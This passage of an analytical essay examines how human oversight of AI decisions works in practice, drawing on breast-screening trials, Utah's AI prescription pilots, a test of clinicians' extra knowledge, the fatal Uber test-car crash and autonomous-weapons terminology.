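There is also some evidence that human review can work in finance. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the AI's advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues gave bankers at a European savings bank the final say over AI investment advice and did not find the inefficient overriding that critics fear. In consumer lending, a bank may also have a legal reason to keep a person involved,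 because the EU's highest court held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

The senior manager needs the reviewers too, because the reasons they record for overriding the model can reveal a gap in it within months. Without those reasons, the bank would have to wait for companies to default.

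## Breast screening and prescribing: how much a doctor must sign

Hospitals need people to check a model's work as much as banks do, but the checking takes up specialists' time. A health service short of radiologists or family doctors will want to know whether it can safely manage with fewer signatures. Sweden tested removing a second radiologist in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. Utah is reducing physicians' checks on AI-issued prescriptions in stages, and the first stages end after only a few hundred patients.

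### One radiologist or two

Many European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammogram. If either suspects cancer, the case normally goes to a consensus meeting, where radiologists review the images together and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses, but spends most of the day reading mammograms of healthy women.

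In the Swedish trial, MASAI, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score. Mammograms with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, which in this kind of software means marking suspicious areas of the image.

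A high score therefore flags a case for extra attention and isn't a diagnosis. A radiologist also looks at the images of women with low scores before they are cleared. This makes MASAI more cautious than a system that sends only flagged cases to a reviewer.

In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. People at the meeting then decided whether to recall the woman. This arrangement found more cancers than conventional reading and kept the radiologists' first opinions independent of the software, but it did not reduce their reading. MASAI greatly reduced the amount of reading, but without keeping those first opinions independent.

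### What MASAI found

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, and that the analysis covered 105,915 of them. The first of three preplanned analyses was a safety check on 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that it found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference just missed statistical significance, so the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

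The later analyses were more favourable. The table combines figures from The ASCO Post, HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
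| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, from the two readings per woman that double reading requires to about 1.12. This implies that roughly one woman in eight still had a second reader.

Interval cancers are the most important test of whether removing the second reader was safe. Jessie Gommers and colleagues report them in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) and define them as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. If single readers had missed many cancers that a second reader would have caught, many of those should have appeared as interval cancers.

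The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was "non-inferior", meaning not worse than double reading by more than a margin fixed beforehand, and it succeeded. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further and reports that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%. But the rates in the table correspond to only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The same caution applies to the 16% fall in invasive interval cancers that Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

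The extra detections are also hard to interpret. AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers than double reading did, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the rest would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women gained from earlier treatment. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, although harmless cancers would often have these features too.

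Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, has the same weakness, because finding more harmless cancers would raise it too. Dividing the cancers found at screening by all cancers found gives 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%, with AI and 5.0/(5.0 + 1.76), or 74%, without it. Later screening rounds should help show how much of this improvement matters to patients.

The evidence for dropping the second reader is still strong compared with the other cases so far. It comes from randomly assigning a large population and measuring an outcome that doesn't depend on whether the radiologists agreed with the software. Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider using AI-supported screening in clinical practice.

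A hospital that wants to rely on the trial needs to copy what the trial did, though. MASAI both changed the number of readers and gave them scores and marks, so the extra cancers may have been found because of the marks. A hospital that adopted only the routing might save time without finding more cancers. The trial also tested only one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0, on Swedish women. Every mammogram had at least one human reader, so the trial did not test screening without a radiologist. That reader may lean towards "normal" after seeing a low score, since supposed AI suggestions strongly swayed radiologists in a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. If so, the trial's results already include that effect, but they can't show how much independent checking the remaining reader does.

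### Utah's stages

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. In October 2025 it signed such an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. A year later it added three more health pilots, including one for new acne prescriptions, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

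The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how an AI system renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national prescription database for a newer dose, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit the guidelines, the system sends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. If they don't, or if the information conflicts, it passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI. The system can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

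The software has more authority in the acne pilot, where it makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment. Nolla Health runs the pilot and charges from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets correspondingly tight limits, restricting Nolla to low-risk creams and gels such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. The system must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

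Both pilots move the physician from a gate to after-the-fact review, and then to a sample.

| Physician's review | Nolla, new acne prescriptions | Doctronic, renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Every decision, after issue | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| A sample, after issue | Weekly | 5–10% each month |

In the later stages, a physician who spots a mistake can still contact the patient and have the company correct the system, but the patient may already have been taking the wrong medicine for days.

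The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the acne pilot's stages differently. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move on only after "hundreds of cases" in which the physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time and the AI blocks every patient it should. Weekly reviews follow, and later a monthly sample of at least 10%. A severe adverse event puts every prescription back under physician review. These conditions are stricter than a patient count alone, and the published accounts don't explain the difference. The protocol attached to the signed agreement is the version that binds Nolla.

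Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce replied a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). By July the board wanted the pilot halted, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. According to a status note on the office's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every renewal about three months after the launch, although headlines described an AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor. The note reports no serious safety incidents and mentions possible vulnerabilities found by outside testers who deliberately attacked the system.

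### What a clean run can show

If physicians check Nolla's first 100 patients and find no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes occasional mistakes will sometimes make none in 100 cases.

If the system makes an error in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

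(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean cases the bound is about 3%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. An error rate of 3% would mean 300 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients, so a clean first stage is fairly weak evidence. It may be enough for acne creams but would not be enough for a blood thinner, which is on Doctronic's original list.

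The calculation also assumes that the physician recognises every error. If the physician catches only 60% of them, a run with no detected errors is more likely and the bound rises to 3/(0.6n).

| Clean cases | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.4% |

Counting different medicines together can also hide a high error rate for a rarely prescribed drug. Doctronic's list had nearly 200 drugs, and the original agreement counted the first 250 patients together. A drug that came up ten times among them could have a 26% error rate and still have a 5% chance of showing no errors. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines, and the office's approval, before that group moves forward. This is an improvement, but a rare drug can still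 move forward because the common drugs in its group had few errors. The state also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital and the heart-rhythm medicine flecainide.

A rule that required a perfect record would often fail a good system, since one with a true error rate of 1% has only a 37% chance of handling 100 cases without an error. This is a reason to allow some disagreements, but each one allowed raises the long-run disagreement rate that a passing system could have. If physicians disagree with 5 of 100 prescriptions, which just meets a 95% standard, the long-run rate could be as high as 10%. For another Utah pilot, which covers renewals in mental health care, the Utah Department of Commerce sets stricter thresholds, requiring agreement above 98% over 250 requests and then above 99% over the next 1,000. A system could pass with at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the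 second, which are compatible with long-run rates of up to about 3.7% and 1.6%.

Doctors can also agree with a recommendation that is wrong. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation before judging the case may go along with it, and two physicians who do so will agree with each other too. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, clinicians agreed with Doctronic's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other, and the system generally erred on the side of caution. The comparison is sensible because doctors differ among themselves, so software shouldn't be expected to match all of them. It would be more convincing if the clinicians had judged the cases without seeing the recommendations and someone had followed up the patients.

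Doctronic's application had relied on a similar comparison. In a study of 500 urgent-care visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study, and handling an urgent-care visit is a different task from renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets.

Finally, some of the evidence from a clean run no longer applies if the company updates the model or advertising brings in a different sort of patient. The monthly sample is supposed to reveal any resulting errors, but it will be slow to reveal rare ones. With one serious error a month and a 10% sample, a physician would take ten months on average to see the first one.

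### Whose licence is behind the prescription

Every prescription in these pilots carries a physician's name, including those that no physician has seen. In the first stage, as on any prescription, the name means that the physician has approved this medicine for this patient and can face a malpractice claim or professional discipline if the approval was careless. The patient can also sue the company.

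Once the checks move to after the prescription is issued, a physician is still named as the prescriber but no longer decides whether to issue it. Under Doctronic's agreement, Utah's licensing division promises not to discipline a provider whose only part in a renewal was to be its named prescriber, as long as the provider had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This seems to be aimed at the later stages, because a physician who examined the file and approved the renewal would have done more than serve as the named prescriber. The promise does not stop a patient from suing, and the company must cover any claims against the state agencies.

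That seems fair to the physician, who would otherwise risk a career over a decision made by software. But it means the sign-off counts for very little, because the named prescriber may know nothing about the case and face no disciplinary risk. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office tells the public that a licensed clinician is still responsible and that the licensing standards are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the promise in the agreement.

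In practice, most of the responsibility in the later stages moves to the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating its system at every stage. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's outputs. Companies in the pilots must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money, so a patient who gets the wrong cream has someone to claim compensation from. It is unclear how a court would divide the damages between a company and a physician who never saw the file.

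### Does the clinician know something the score doesn't?

Before removing a clinician from a decision, a hospital would like to know whether the clinician has useful information that the software lacks. A high agreement rate can't settle this, for the same reason a low override rate can't.

Comparing a doctor's accuracy with a score's can't show whether the doctor notices important things that aren't in the record, because a tired or inconsistent doctor may notice them and still do worse than the score overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for that extra knowledge.

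If a doctor admits one of two patients with identical recorded facts to hospital and sends the other home, and only the admitted patient turns out to need urgent treatment, swapping the two decisions on paper would make both wrong. One such pair could be luck, so the test repeats the swap over many pairs. If the doctors were using only the recorded facts, their choice of which matched patient to admit would be unrelated to which one got worse, and swapping would reduce errors about as often as it increased them. If swapping mostly makes the decisions worse, the doctors must have been using something outside the record.

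In symbols, let X be the recorded facts, Y the outcome and Ŷ the doctor's prediction. The hypothesis that the doctor adds nothing is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that once X is known, the doctor's prediction carries no further information about the outcome. The test makes many copies of the data, swaps each pair's predictions with a probability of one half, and counts how often a shuffled copy has fewer errors than the real decisions. If that almost never happens, the hypothesis is very unlikely to be true. Nobody has to build a model of how doctors think or choose a particular algorithm to compare them with.

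Alur and colleagues tested it on 3,617 patients with gut bleeding at three American emergency departments. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for blood pressure, haemoglobin, fainting and other factors. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

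| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients needing hospital who were admitted | Share of other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A cut-off of 1, within the range guidelines use, was more accurate than the doctors and missed hardly any more of the patients in danger than they did. A cut-off of 7 gave the most correct decisions but would have sent home 27% of the people who needed care.

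The doctors seem to have used information that the score lacks, which is a reason not to let the score decide alone, even though the evidence above might support doing so. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical recorded facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, usually because the doctors had treated both patients alike. If the doctors had known only the nine facts in the score, the chance of such a lopsided split would be less than one in ten billion, about the same as getting two or fewer heads in 44 coin tosses.

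The doctors clearly knew something that the score left out, perhaps that a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous. Because they admitted nearly everyone, their knowledge showed mainly in which patients they chose to send home.

The title of a more recent paper, *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026), distinguishes having that knowledge from how much it improves decisions. Each harmful swap creates two errors and each helpful one removes two. Shuffling the decisions at random would swap half the pairs, adding about 40 errors among 2,000 patients, or 2 percentage points. That is less than the 5 points by which the cut-off of 1 beat the doctors. So the doctors had real information but still made worse decisions overall than a simple sum of points. The obvious remedy is to let the score set the baseline and have the doctor flag exceptions with a reason,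 but this study did not test that.

The test has other limits. It can show only that doctors know more than the nine facts, and software that read the full medical record might also pick up the blood thinners. It needs closely matched patients, who are hard to find when a model uses hundreds of facts. It also assumes that the doctor's decision doesn't change the outcome, but a hospital stay might prevent the emergency that would have justified it. Alur and colleagues warn against treating a failed test as a recommendation to automate.

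Utah could run the test, but its first stage has too few patients. The emergency data gave 44 informative pairs out of 1,000. At that rate, Nolla's first 100 patients, who make at most 50 pairs, would give about two. The state would also need to track what happened to the patients, because agreement with the AI can't serve as the outcome.

The renewal pilot has a more basic problem, which is that the reviewing physician works mainly from a history the AI has taken, whereas an emergency doctor sees the patient. The reviewer may well correct a misapplied guideline, but is much less likely to learn a fact that the system missed. If Utah wants its reviewers to contribute private information, some of them will have to talk to patients.

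### When the AI gets worse

All this evidence describes an AI as it was when tested. If it later becomes less reliable, a hospital may be relying on its doctors to notice. In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, 48 physicians judged heart sounds while the AI's reliability fell in steps. Few noticed, and forming their own view first did not help. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) likewise found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

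Forming a view first gives the doctor an opinion that the AI has not influenced, but it doesn't tell the doctor who is right when the two disagree. A simple calculation suggests that counting disagreements is also a poor way to detect a drop in the AI's accuracy. Suppose a physician correctly classifies 75% of recordings as normal or abnormal, and the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share of recordings on which they disagree will rise from 30% to 40%. Over 20 recordings, that is a change from about six disagreements to eight, which hardly anyone would notice. A modest physician might also attribute the two extra disagreements to their own mistakes.

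The experiment involved a small group of 48 physicians and a narrow task, interpreting heart sounds. In a clinic, a doctor might have an ultrasound scan, the patient's symptoms or a colleague's opinion to compare with the AI's answer. But a real system may get worse over months rather than within an experiment, and the doctor may see only a few relevant patients a week.

A hospital can make a decline in the AI's accuracy easier to detect by regularly testing it on recordings for which a scan has already established the diagnosis. If accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, the expected number of errors on 20 such recordings would rise from two to six.

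## The Uber test-car death in Tempe: the person who answered for it

A doctor who overlooks a decline in an AI's accuracy may get another chance at the patient's next appointment, but the person supervising a self-driving test car may have only two or three seconds to react. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors criminally charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, but not Uber.

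Vasquez was on the loop. The software did all the driving on a route that Uber had mapped in advance, and she was supposed to watch the road, notice if something went wrong and take over herself. Uber had decided how the software would behave in an emergency, when it would warn her, and how many people would be in the car.

### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

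| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
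| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency, but no hard braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; the car plans to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, yet after each reclassification the software treated her as a new object with no history of sideways movement. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

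When the software finally identified an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within Uber's limits of 7 metres per second squared for deceleration and 5 metres per second cubed for the rate at which deceleration increased. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

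A rough calculation suggests that the limits mattered as much as the pause. At 1.2 seconds the car was doing 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, about 22 metres from the point of impact. On that road its brakes could manage about 9 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance was

19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres.

Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. Within Uber's limits, the braking would have taken over a second to build up, so even without the pause, the car would have struck her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39.

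The changing classifications could have served as a deviation flag. If software labels the same object a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle within about three seconds, its prediction of where the object is going deserves little trust. Uber had not set up the software to warn the operator when its classifications kept changing.

Vasquez had put her phone in the centre console before leaving the garage, and it streamed a television show throughout the drive. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the console. Her last glance there began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show no interaction at the time.

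The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond. The car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with a clear view of a lit road, and would have stopped in time if full braking had begun within the next 1.9 seconds. A simple stopping-distance calculation puts that limit at about 2.6 seconds.

### Watching for a failure that rarely comes

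Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching an uneventful display applies fairly well to this job. Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes and had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all.

The NTSB cites research on "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely than it requires. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when they are rare, so a more reliable system can make its supervisor worse at catching the remaining errors. The NTSB had also identified inattention and overreliance on automation in Florida and California crashes that involved drivers using systems that required constant supervision.

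The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction both deliberate and a typical effect of complacency. Complacency may have contributed, since people are more likely to risk watching a programme in a car that seems to drive itself well. But it explains a wandering gaze better than a decision to watch a television show. Vasquez had set up the phone before that night's drive began, so tiredness from watching the road cannot be the whole explanation.

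Even an attentive person needs time to take over. About 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez received an alert that the software was disengaging and took control three seconds later. A car at 44 mph travels about 59 metres in that time. The alarm before the collision gave her only 0.2 seconds, so it was of little use, although one response to one alert can't establish a general take-over time.

More time to respond does not always help. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed the aircraft to its pilots. One pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pointing it down. The pilots had more than four minutes but never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board died. Two of the three had flown mostly in Airbus aircraft, where pilots spend more time monitoring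 systems than flying by hand, and loss of skill may have contributed. A test-car operator has a much simpler job, since braking would usually be enough, but has far less time.

### Uber's choices

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet to make recording easier and assigned both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The second person in Uber's cars had been there mainly to record events, but could also have noticed a hazard or a colleague watching television.

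Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber's engineers worked with Volvo to solve both problems.

Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber still identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan.

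When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. These measures were available before the crash, and Uber had previously used a second person.

### The nearest human

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to Houck in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and the company closed its Tempe operation.

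Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator can similarly absorb blame and so protect the technology's reputation. The article is about public perceptions of blame rather than theories of legal liability, though it suggests that these perceptions can influence the theories. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the operator.

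Elish's clearest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early news coverage blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading.

Vasquez, by contrast, had a clear view through the windscreen and a working brake pedal, though she couldn't change how the software classified objects. Uber's policy banned phone use, and Arizona law forbids drivers from watching video. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, when accounts still differed over whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or at the car's touchscreen. Given the later evidence, it is hard to argue that blaming her was a mistake.

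Elish's idea fits the treatment of everyone else better. The death had several causes, and Vasquez controlled only one of them.

| Change before the crash | Who could have made it | Evidence that it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Operator watches the road | Vasquez | NTSB estimate of two to four seconds to respond |
| Volvo's automatic braking stays on | Uber | Volvo simulation avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations |
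| Software keeps an object's history and allows for jaywalking | Uber | Uber simulation began braking more than four seconds before the original impact |
| Second operator stays in the car | Uber | Plausible, but nobody tested it |

Both companies had a stake in the results of their simulations, and Volvo's assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, ran a physical test with a dummy and a bicycle, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

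The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. The NTSB does not decide legal blame, but criminal law usually has to, and it is easier to prove that one person watched television than that several managers committed a crime by making a staffing decision. This may explain why Vasquez was punished, but it does not make the punishment a sensible way to prevent another death. Although it gives other operators a reason to put their phones away, it gives companies little reason to keep a second person in the car.

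Vasquez would have been a much better example of a moral crumple zone if she had simply lost concentration after half an hour of uneventful driving. Uber's arrangement would have failed in that case too, because it depended on one person staying alert and gave her almost no warning.

### Britain separates the user from the driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with the problem by changing who is responsible for the driving. If an authorised self-driving feature is switched on, the person in a position to take control becomes the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. In most other respects the law still treats them as the driver.

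Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives, as the law firm CMS explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under the Act, companies can be fined and the government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold safety information or give false safety information, and senior managers can be liable. This liability is narrower than a senior manager's responsibility at a British bank, because approving a poor staffing plan is not in itself an information offence.

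The user's immunity can end while the software is still driving. If the vehicle issues a "transition demand", telling the user to take over, the user has a set period to respond. The immunity generally ends when that period does, unless the vehicle has broken certain requirements for handling the situation. A user who relies on the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no such period had expired, so the vehicle's records could be decisive.

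The length of the transition period will therefore matter a great deal. Elish criticises aviation rules under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the handover then fails, only the pilot can be at fault under these rules. A transition period too short for an ordinary person to take control would recreate this problem on the road.

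The Act would not have protected Vasquez. Her car was a prototype that needed constant supervision, whereas the British scheme covers vehicles that can drive safely and legally without it. A safety operator in a similar test car would still be the driver.

Much of the scheme is not yet working. The government's consultation on the safety principles that will help decide which vehicles qualify closed only on September 9, 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The immunity has therefore probably not protected anyone yet. The part of the Act that allows permits for automated passenger services came into force on May 15, as Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* records.

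London's first robotaxi service, which Uber and the British company Wayve launched in September, did not use that route. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars have private hire licences, so the law requires a human driver. A photograph in the Associated Press's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver with his hands ready to intervene. Eight years after Tempe, the service still depends on a person watching software drive, although the software comes from a different company and has had years more development.

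### Remote staff who answer questions

Driverless services avoid the vigilance problem by not assigning a person to watch each car. Elish reports that Google's self-driving programme changed direction after concluding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which the car drives until something difficult happens and a person then has to take over. At Waymo, the company that grew out of that programme, the car's software sends a request to a remote worker when it can't determine how to proceed. The worker might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round an obstacle, but the software keeps driving.

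In this arrangement the software raises the deviation flag and a person responds to it. Answering specific questions is much easier to do well than watching an empty road. But the car has to detect that it needs help and be able to stop safely while it waits. The Tempe software did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and a remote worker who received a question then could have done nothing. Remote assistance is therefore useful when the car hesitates or the road is blocked, but almost useless when the software makes a mistake at speed and does not detect it.

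The company's staffing decisions also matter as much as they did in Tempe. In an invented example, 100 cars each send a question every two hours on average, and each question takes about a minute to answer. One worker would be busy for 50 minutes of every hour. If the questions arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of five minutes with one worker and about 13 seconds with two.

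British law also makes a company responsible for this. A vehicle that drives with nobody in a position to take control needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys, in addition to the entity responsible for its driving. The operator must know where the vehicles are, maintain and insure them, and run them safely, much as a bus company does, but it doesn't have to watch every car. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor this oversight is a crime under the Act, punishable by up to life imprisonment if it kills someone.

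The remote worker's position is less clear. The user-in-charge immunity covers only a person inside the vehicle, so a worker who gives bad advice from an office cannot rely on it. The worker might not count as driving, since the software can reject the advice. But if a car crashes after following a worker's suggestion, the records will contain the worker's name and the suggestion, and investigators will have to look further to find out how many cars the worker was handling.

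## Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

A driverless car can wait while a remote worker takes a minute to decide how to help it past a blocked lane. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American air-defence crew had about a minute to decide whether an object flying towards them was a missile. They fired at what turned out to be a British aircraft. Arguments over decisions like this one popularised the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" and produced the phrase "meaningful human control".

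### Where the terms come from

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, called for a ban on weapons that could choose and attack targets without human intervention. It sorted robotic weapons by whether a human was in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. A weapon with a human in the loop could use force only on a human command. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) finds the phrase "human in the loop" earlier, in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA.

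Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human might as well have been absent. It also cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots but warned that an operator who rubber-stamped attacks would not provide effective oversight.

DiNapoli, another US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the term "loop" altogether, partly because it sets no standard for how much the human must do. The label also depends on which decision is meant, as with the car that asks before changing lanes but brakes by itself. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft for which a fighter pilot "calls plays". The pilot is in the loop if the loop includes giving the order, but perhaps only on the loop if it covers just the attack. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, would consider a human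 who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

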